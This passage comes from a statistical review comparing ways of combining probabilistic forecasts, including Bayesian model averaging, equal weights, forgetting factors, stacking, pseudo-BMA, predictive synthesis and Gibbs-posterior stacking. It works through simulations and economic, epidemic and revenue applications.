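| Best single model, in hindsight | −0.539 | −0.309 | −0.117 |

BMA beat equal weights in all three countries. On average, it gave the outcome 4% more density in the United States, 36% more in the United Kingdom and 11% more in Norway. Its total lead was about 5 log points in the United States and Norway and 16 in the United Kingdom.

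In the United Kingdom and Norway, the best model was a random walk for annual inflation. It led throughout the Norwegian sample, and BMA should do well when one model leads consistently. BMA's scores in both countries are very close to the random walk's, so BMA probably put most of its weight on that model. The priors may have contributed to this. Kascha and Ravazzolo used very vague priors, which lower the marginal likelihood of models with many coefficients, and the random walk has no coefficients to estimate.

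The equal-weight pool did worse partly because it included poor models. One autoregression scored between −1.3 and −2.1 in the three countries, yet the pool gave it the same weight as the best model. Kascha and Ravazzolo also tried dropping the one to eight models with the worst past scores and weighting the rest equally. They chose how many to drop based on past performance, so a forecaster could have done the same at the time. The trimmed pool beat BMA in the United States and Norway but not in the United Kingdom.

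Equal weights forecast the mean better than BMA in the United States (root-mean-square error of 0.454 against 0.477) and Norway (0.253 against 0.264), but not in the United Kingdom. In Norway, a normal forecast with the equal-weight pool's root-mean-square error and a constant, correct width would have scored about −0.04, far above the pool's actual −0.23, so the pool's main fault was in the shape or width of its distribution. The same calculation for BMA gives −0.09, close to its actual −0.12.

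### Discounting old scores

A forecaster can also make older scores count for less in the weights. Dynamic model averaging does this with a forgetting factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks every past score a little each period. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (Luo, Kang and Luo, 2025) traces the method to work by Adrian Raftery and others in 2010. Dynamic model averaging also updates each model's parameters as data arrive, but the forgetting factor's effect on the weights is easy to understand separately.

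Let $d_t$ be the difference between two models' log scores in period $t$, and let $\ell_t$ be their log odds after that period's outcome. Starting from equal weights, a forgetting factor $\alpha$ gives

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\ell_{t-1} + d_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha^{\,t-s}\, d_s .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary BMA. With $\alpha = 0.95$, a score from 20 quarters ago counts 36% as much as the latest one, and a score from 60 quarters ago counts 5%. In a long record, the weights on all the scores add up to

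$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20,$$

so the method has an effective memory of about 20 observations.

In the example of the break in volatility, the wide model's lead then levels off at about 15 log points instead of reaching 48. After the break, the lead shrinks by 5% each quarter, and the narrow model's gains reduce it further. The narrow model takes the lead after six years instead of 38.

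Computing the weights over a rolling window is a cruder way to discount old scores, because it counts the latest scores in full and ignores the rest. With a window of 20 quarters, the narrow model gets the largest weight after 15 quarters.

Forgetting makes the weights noisier, as a short sample would. In the earlier example, where model A is slightly closer to the truth than model B and nothing changes, a forgetting factor of 0.95 makes the log odds fluctuate around a mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.6, no matter how long the record grows.

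| Scores used for the weights | Quarters until the right model leads after the break | Chance that the worse model leads after 400 quarters without a break |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted equally | 153 | 2% |
| All, with a forgetting factor of 0.95 | 24 | 27% |
| Latest 20 only | 15 | 33% |

The figures for the break use average score differences, so the timing would vary from sample to sample.

Forgetting also helps even without breaks, because it stops small advantages from accumulating into near certainty. At the average log odds of 1.0, model A gets a weight of about 0.7, which happens to be close to its weight in the optimal pool. But two models with larger score differences would still get extreme weights, and no single forgetting factor suits every case.

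### Rolling weights for oil prices, inflation and growth

Luo and colleagues compare equal weights with two versions of BMA. One calculates a single set of weights from the full sample, and the other recalculates its weights from the latest 24 months. The full-sample version uses hindsight because its weights depend on outcomes that came after most of the forecasts.

The forecasts cover the real price of oil from 1992 to 2024, using five models, and US inflation and GDP growth from 1970 to 2009, using six. The table shows log scores with their signs reversed, so lower is better.

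| Forecast | Range of single models | Equal weights | Full-sample BMA | 24-month BMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, one month ahead | 1.93 to 1.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.15 |
| Oil price, six months ahead | 2.73 to 2.86 | 3.33 | 3.32 | 2.72 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.38 to 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.24 |
| GDP growth, one quarter ahead | 1.19 to 1.41 | 3.18 | 2.90 | 1.76 |

Rolling weights beat full-sample weights in every row, and they beat equal weights in every row except inflation. However, these scores cannot come from linear pools. An equal-weight linear pool never scores worse than the average of its models, and a linear pool with any fixed weights never scores worse than its worst model. Here, every equal-weight score is worse than the models' average, and every full-sample BMA score is worse than the worst model's.

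One possible explanation is that Luo and colleagues averaged simulated outcomes from the models instead of averaging the densities. Averaging one independent draw from each of five similar forecasts would cut the variance to a fifth. That would worsen the score of a well-calibrated forecast by about 1.2, close to the gap of about 1.0 for oil one month ahead. Rolling weights may then look better only because they concentrate on fewer models, which narrows the distribution less. The table is therefore weak evidence about how rolling weights perform when the densities themselves are averaged.

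The new method in the paper treats the weights as hidden quantities that drift over time and tracks them with a particle filter, which simulates many possible paths for the weights. It also favours models whose forecasts differ from the others. Its reported score for oil one month ahead is 0.64, far better than any single model's. But the published algorithm uses each outcome to update the weights before using those weights to forecast the same outcome. If the code follows this order, the method's scores are too good and do not measure real forecasting performance.

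The errors of the mean forecasts are a more reliable measure of rolling BMA's performance, because averaging draws and averaging densities give the same mean. For oil, the 24-month weights had a root-mean-square error 4% below that of full-sample BMA one month ahead, 11% below three months ahead and 2% below six months ahead. The reduction was 3% for inflation and under 1% for GDP growth. The full-sample weights had larger errors each time even though they used later data, which suggests that the best weights changed during the sample. Compared with equal weights, the 24-month weights reduced the error by 2% to 7%.

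## Choosing weights by forecast score instead of posterior probability

Discounting old scores keeps BMA's weights from settling permanently, but the weights still depend only on how well each model forecasts on its own. A more direct remedy is to choose the weights that give the combined forecast the best score. The optimal pool does this for time series, and Yao and colleagues extended the idea to data with no time order.

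### Eight wrong models

In their first example, the data come from N(3.4,1) and there are eight candidate models: N(1,1), N(2,1), ..., N(8,1). None of the models is true, and none has parameters to estimate. The expected log score of a model with mean $m$ is $(m-3.4)^2/2$ below that of the true distribution. The shortfall is 0.08 for N(3,1) and 0.18 for N(4,1), so N(3,1) gains an average of 0.10 per observation on N(4,1), the next best model.

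For a single outcome $y$, the log score of N(3,1) minus that of N(4,1) is $3.5-y$, which has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After $n$ observations, the total difference has a mean of $0.1n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. N(4,1) is still ahead in 35% of samples of 15 observations and in 8% of samples of 200. The BMA weight on N(3,1) approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

The best mixture gives N(3,1) a weight of 0.62, N(4,1) a weight of 0.38 and the other six models nothing.

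| Forecast | Expected log score per observation |
|---|---|
| True distribution, N(3.4,1) | −1.419 |
| Best mixture of the eight models | −1.430 |
| N(3,1) and N(4,1), half each | −1.435 |
| N(3,1), BMA's eventual choice | −1.499 |
| All eight models, equally weighted | −2.10 |

The best mixture makes up most of N(3,1)'s shortfall, and an even split between the two closest models does almost as well. But equal weights on all eight models do far worse than BMA, because they put three quarters of the weight on models that fit badly. Yao and colleagues did not include an equal-weight pool in their comparison.

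Stacking chooses model weights by forecast score. In simulations with 500 datasets at each of several sample sizes, it had a better log score than BMA except when the sample was extremely small.

They also fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4,1) to the list. Each copy gets its own prior probability, so five copies together start with five times the prior weight of N(3,1), an advantage of 1.6 log points. This is slightly more than N(3,1)'s average lead of 1.5. BMA's forecasts got worse as the copies accumulated, while stacking's did not change because a duplicate model adds no new mixtures.

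### Stacking step by step

1. For each observation $y_i$, fit every model to the other $n-1$ observations. Record the density $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ that model $k$ then gives to the observation left out.
2. Arrange these densities in a table with one row per observation and one column per model.
3. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that maximise
$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i}).$$
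4. Refit each model to all the data and mix their forecasts using these weights.

Leaving out each observation in turn keeps flexible models from scoring well by fitting noise. It also removes most of the influence of vague priors, as dropping a model's first forecasts does.

Fitting every model $n$ times can be slow, so Yao and colleagues use an approximation that starts by fitting each model once and drawing many parameter values $\theta^s$ from its posterior. To imitate leaving out $y_i$, they weight each draw by $1/p(y_i \mid \theta^s)$, which reverses that observation's effect on the posterior. A few draws can get enormous weights, so they smooth the largest 20% of the weights using a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to them. If the fitted distribution has too heavy a tail (a shape parameter above 0.7), they refit the model without $y_i$.

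Leaving out one observation at a time does not suit forecasting, because the prediction for this month would use next month's data. The time-series version, called the optimal pool, replaces $p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})$ with $p_k(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$. When the horizon is $h$ periods, the forecast uses data only up to $t-h$.

### Where stacking is unstable

Yao and colleagues also tested stacking on regressions with 15 predictors and 5 to 200 observations. In one version, each model used only one predictor, so none of them was the true model. Stacking did best at nearly every sample size. BMA did better than picking one model, but that advantage vanished as its weight concentrated on one model.

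In the other version, the first model used the first predictor, the second used the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the last model was true. With large samples, most methods put all their weight on the true model, but BMA did not and scored much worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. BMA's guarantee applies to performance averaged over those priors, but the simulation used one particular set of coefficients.

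This version of stacking was unstable when the sample was very small, because the leave-one-out scores approximated performance on new data poorly, especially for the larger models. Yao and colleagues found the approximation unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. A model with 15 coefficients would need at least 75 observations, or almost 19 years of quarterly data.

### Pseudo-BMA and the bootstrap

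Pseudo-BMA is a simpler use of the same leave-one-out scores. It adds up each model's scores and exponentiates the total:

$$w_k \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_k(y_i \mid y_{-i})\Bigr).$$

Pseudo-BMA uses the BMA formula but replaces each model's log marginal likelihood with its total leave-one-out log score. As in BMA, small advantages add up across observations until one model has nearly all the weight.

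Yao and colleagues make the weights less extreme with a Bayesian bootstrap, which accounts for how the scores could have differed in another sample. They draw random weights with mean one for the $n$ observations, then recalculate each model's total score and the model weights. They repeat this many times and average the model weights.

Suppose the only candidates are N(3,1) and N(4,1), and N(3,1)'s lead in the sample equals its expected lead. After 100 observations that lead is 10, with a standard error of 10. N(4,1) is therefore ahead in some bootstrap samples, which pulls the average weight on N(3,1) below one.

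| Observations | Pseudo-BMA weight on N(3,1) | Weight after the bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.84 |
| 400 | over 0.999 | 0.98 |

The bootstrapped weight is close to the probability that N(3,1) is the better of the two models. That probability goes to one as evidence accumulates, while the best weight stays at 0.62. The bootstrap therefore delays the concentration of weight on one model but doesn't prevent it. Yao and colleagues recommend it as an alternative to stacking that needs less computation, though stacking scored better in their simulations when none of the models was true.

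### Treating forecasts as data

N(3.4,1) is not a mixture of the candidate models, so no linear pool can reproduce it, even with the best weights. Yao and colleagues point this out, and Yoo (2018) repeats it in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. The best mixture has a variance of about 1.24 instead of 1, again because averaging forecasts with different means adds width.

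Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis*, describe a framework that allows other kinds of combination. The forecaster treats the models' densities as data and builds a further model of how they relate to the outcome. If $h_k$ is model $k$'s predictive density, the combined forecast is

$$p(y) = \int \alpha(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \prod_{k=1}^{n} h_k(x_k)\, dx_1 \cdots dx_n .$$

The function $\alpha$ is the distribution the forecaster would use if each model gave only one number, $x_k$. To simulate the combined forecast, we draw one number from each model's density and then draw $y$ from $\alpha$ given those numbers.

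If $\alpha$ puts probability $w_k$ on the number $x_k$, the result is a linear pool. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ is a normal distribution with mean $0.6x_1+0.4x_2$ and variance 0.48. Combining N(3,1) and N(4,1) then gives a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance $0.36+0.16+0.48=1$, which is the true distribution. A suitable $\alpha$ can also correct a model's bias or allow for models that make the same mistakes, but the forecaster has to choose its form and estimate its parameters.

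Johnson and West tried one version on the price of the euro in dollars over the last 100 trading days of 2016. They combined three autoregressions with changing coefficients and a model of a local trend. BMA's weight concentrated on one model, while the weights in their synthesis stayed spread out. BMA's log score was still 1.0% better than the synthesis's, and the equal-weight pool's was 0.1% better than the synthesis's. One of the autoregressions beat all three combinations. The differences are too small and the period too short to rank the methods, but there is no sign that the more flexible method helped.

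### Putting a distribution on the weights

Stacking produces a single set of weights, however little data there is. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, instead calculate a probability distribution over all possible weights:

$$\pi(w \mid y) \propto \pi(w)\,\exp\Bigl(-\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CRPS}_t(w)\Bigr).$$

Here $\pi(w)$ is a prior over the weights and $\text{CRPS}_t(w)$ is the pool's CRPS in period $t$. A distribution like this, with a score in place of the log-likelihood, is called a Gibbs posterior. Martin and colleagues describe the wider development it belongs to, in which forecasters who know their model is wrong replace the likelihood with a measure of forecast accuracy.

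The Gibbs posterior is a distribution over mixtures of models, not over single models like BMA's posterior, so it can concentrate on a mixture as data accumulate. For time series, Wadsworth and Niemi reduce the weight on each past score by 2% for every period that passes.

The prior can pull the weights towards equality. With four models, a flat prior gives each weight a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.19. Wadsworth and Niemi's stronger prior reduces the standard deviation to 0.03. The number $\eta$ determines how quickly the data outweigh the prior. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so $\eta=1$ would have a different effect if the same series were measured in thousands.

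Wadsworth and Niemi use the average weights from this distribution for their forecasts. Averaging the forecasts over the whole distribution would give the same result, because a linear pool is linear in its weights. Uncertainty about the weights is useful to report, but the forecast depends only on their average.

### What the recent experiments compared

*A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a method meant to improve on stacking in small samples. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (Matano and Irie, 2026) proposes letting each model's weight vary with the value of the outcome. Only some tests of the new methods included both BMA and equal weights.

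| Test | Data for choosing the weights | BMA included | Equal weights included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, simulations | 3 to 200 observations | Yes | No |
| Johnson and West, euro price | Up to 100 days | Yes | Yes |
| Wadsworth and Niemi, fixed mixture | 10 to 200 observations | Yes | Yes |
| Wadsworth and Niemi, changing mixture | Up to 49 periods | Yes | Yes |
| Wadsworth and Niemi, simulated epidemics | Up to 29 weekly forecasts | Yes | Yes |
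| Wadsworth and Niemi, US flu | Up to 28 weeks per region | Yes | Yes |
| Vassend, 12 datasets | 85% of 65 to 30,161 rows | No | No |
| Matano and Irie, simulations | 10, 100 or 1,000 observations | No | Yes |
| Matano and Irie, theatre revenue | 42 or 52 film programmes | No | No |

### Stacking with a Gibbs posterior

In Wadsworth and Niemi's first simulation, 65% of outcomes come from N(3,1) and 35% from N(6.5,1). The six candidate models have means of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and a variance of 1. In their illustration, BMA put nearly all its weight on one model after only ten observations. In the long run it selects N(4,1), whose expected log score is −2.84, compared with −2.49 for an equal-weight pool of all six models. As the sample grew, stacking with a Gibbs posterior scored clearly better than BMA. It also scored better than both BMA and equal weights in the second simulation, where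 the shares of the two distributions drifted over 50 periods.

Wadsworth and Niemi's third simulation was closer to a real forecasting problem. They simulated 3,000 epidemics of 35 weeks and combined four models' forecasts for the next week. With a flat prior, their method lost much of its advantage. With the strong prior towards equal weights, it had the best average log score and CRPS in most weeks. The flat prior was among the best by median scores, so shrinkage seems to have helped mainly by preventing occasional very bad forecasts. Shrinkage also made the forecasts less well calibrated, with PIT values much like those of equal weights.

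They then combined real one-week-ahead forecasts of flu hospital admissions for the 2023–24 season, covering the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. The table also includes adaptive variable selection, a method related to BMA that can weight models by scores other than the likelihood.

| Ranking by average CRPS | Gibbs stacking | BMA | Adaptive variable selection | Equal weights |
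|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, out of 53 regions | 31 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Worst, out of 53 regions | 3 | 14 | 0 | 36 |
| Best, out of 29 weeks | 14 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Worst, out of 29 weeks | 3 | 7 | 0 | 19 |

Equal weights came last in 36 of the 53 regions, so BMA beat them in at least that many. This is one of the clearer results in BMA's favour, but it comes from a single season in which many regions had flu waves at about the same time. The rankings also don't show how large the differences were.

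The median forecast, which needs no estimated weights, was a stronger simple benchmark than the equal-weight mean. In a separate comparison that combined the forecasts quantile by quantile and scored the results with the WIS, Gibbs stacking was best in 31 regions, the median in 21 and the equal-weight mean in one.

Wadsworth and Niemi used the flat prior for flu, so these results do not test the shrinkage that worked well in the simulated epidemics. They also included only teams that submitted a forecast every week, so they avoided the missing forecasts that complicate weighting in practice.

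### Divergence-based weights

Vassend starts from the models' fit to the data they were trained on, which is usually too good. He estimates each model's "optimism", $o_k$, which is how much its total log score on the training data exceeds its score on new data. He then chooses the weights to minimise

$$\sum_k w_k \log\frac{w_k}{v_k} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_i), \qquad v_k \propto e^{-o_k},$$

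where $p_k(y_i)$ is the density after fitting the model to all the data. The first term penalises weights that stray from $v_k$, which are lower for models that overfit more. The second is the pool's log score with the sign reversed, and it grows with the sample. The penalty therefore matters most when data are scarce, and the method behaves like stacking when they are plentiful.

Vassend tested this on 12 public datasets, mostly medical or financial, using six machine-learning models. The table shows average log scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Exponentiated weights are similar to pseudo-BMA but use five-fold cross-validation.

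| Dataset | Rows | Divergence-based | Stacking | Exponentiated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Fertility | 99 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| German credit | 999 | 0.481 | 0.483 | 0.495 |
| Income | 30,161 | 0.326 | 0.321 | 0.345 |
| Average of all 12 | – | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.344 |

On the smallest dataset, the new method gave the outcomes about 1.7% more probability than stacking did. On the largest, stacking was ahead by 0.5%. With differences this small, it matters that the test left out an equal-weight pool, which might have matched the new method on the small datasets, where estimating weights is hardest. The data were also not time series, so the test provides little evidence about weights that must adapt to a changing economy.

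In a separate regression experiment, replacing $v_k$ with equal weights made the predictions much worse. This is not strong evidence against shrinking towards equality in general, because Vassend's method scores models on their own training data, so equal $v_k$ would leave nothing to correct for overfitting. Stacking avoids this problem by scoring models on left-out data.

Vassend also repeated Yao and colleagues' regressions with one predictor per model. He found that bootstrapped pseudo-BMA beat stacking in samples of fewer than 100 observations, whereas Yao and colleagues had found that stacking did better even in small samples. He could not find the cause of the discrepancy. The case for stacking in small samples is therefore weaker than the original results suggested.

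### Weights that depend on the outcome

One model may describe ordinary outcomes well while another describes extremes better. Matano and Irie use Bayesian predictive synthesis to give each model more weight in the range where it does best. They score each model with a straight line or a quadratic curve and convert the scores into weights that sum to one. They also shift and widen the models' forecasts to correct for errors.

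They tested it on two artificial distributions. The first follows a narrow normal distribution within 2 units of zero and a wide one outside that range. The second is narrow below zero and wide above it, and both candidate models have the wrong mean and spread. The table shows average log scores on 10,000 new outcomes. Higher scores are better.

| Distribution and method | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
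|---|---|---|---|
| First: equal weights | −2.65 | −2.64 | −2.64 |
| First: optimal pool | −2.50 | −2.49 | −2.50 |
| First: outcome-dependent, quadratic | −2.53 | −2.48 | −2.47 |
| Second: equal weights | −2.22 | −2.21 | −2.19 |
| Second: optimal pool | −2.21 | −2.10 | −2.07 |
| Second: corrected forecasts, nearly constant weights | −1.99 | −1.90 | −1.83 |
| Second: outcome-dependent, quadratic | −1.95 | −1.87 | −1.82 |

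For the first distribution, the simpler optimal pool did better with ten observations, and the new method led by only 0.03 with 1,000. For the second, the new method led the optimal pool by 0.25 with 1,000 observations. But an older version of the synthesis, whose weights were nearly constant in this test, did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting the two models' forecasts, which a forecaster could do without outcome-dependent weights.

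The equal-weight pool was also at a disadvantage because a third of its weight went to N(0,100), a deliberately vague distribution that the synthesis uses as a fallback. Without it, equal weights on the two real candidates would score about −2.57 for the first distribution, closing roughly half the gap to the optimal pool. Each entry in the table comes from a single training sample, so the results for ten observations could easily change in another run.

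Matano and Irie also forecast revenue at two cinemas from one expert's estimates of five quantiles. Compared with a normal distribution fitted to those quantiles, the quadratic version raised the average log score from −0.059 to −0.047 at one cinema and from −0.325 to −0.213 at the other. The total gains were only 0.3 log points over 26 film programmes at the first and 2.4 over 21 at the second.

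### Do these methods solve the problem?

Yao and colleagues argue that stacking is the appropriate version of BMA when none of the models is true. Stacking fixes BMA's central fault in that setting, because its weights need not converge on one model. But the forecaster still has to estimate the weights from limited data, and how much stacking helps depends on the method it is compared with.

In the N(3.4,1) example, suppose the forecaster already knows that only N(3,1) and N(4,1) are worth using. The best mixture of the two scores 0.069 per observation higher than N(3,1) alone. By the earlier rule, estimating each free weight lowers the score by about $1/(2n)$ per observation, so the estimated mixture beats N(3,1) after about seven observations. The best mixture scores only 0.005 higher than an even split, so beating the even split takes about 100 observations. If all eight models are in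 the pool, equal weights score 0.67 per observation below the best mixture, and even a rough estimate of the weights would be a large improvement.

Shrinking the weights towards equality reduces the error from estimating them, but the forecaster has to decide how strongly to shrink. More flexible combinations have more parameters to estimate. None of the methods can find the right weights in advance if the best model is about to change, as it did during the COVID-19 waves. A forecaster with a short record and a few reasonable models therefore has little reason to expect these methods to beat equal weights. There is more reason to use them when the record is long or some models deserve almost no weight.
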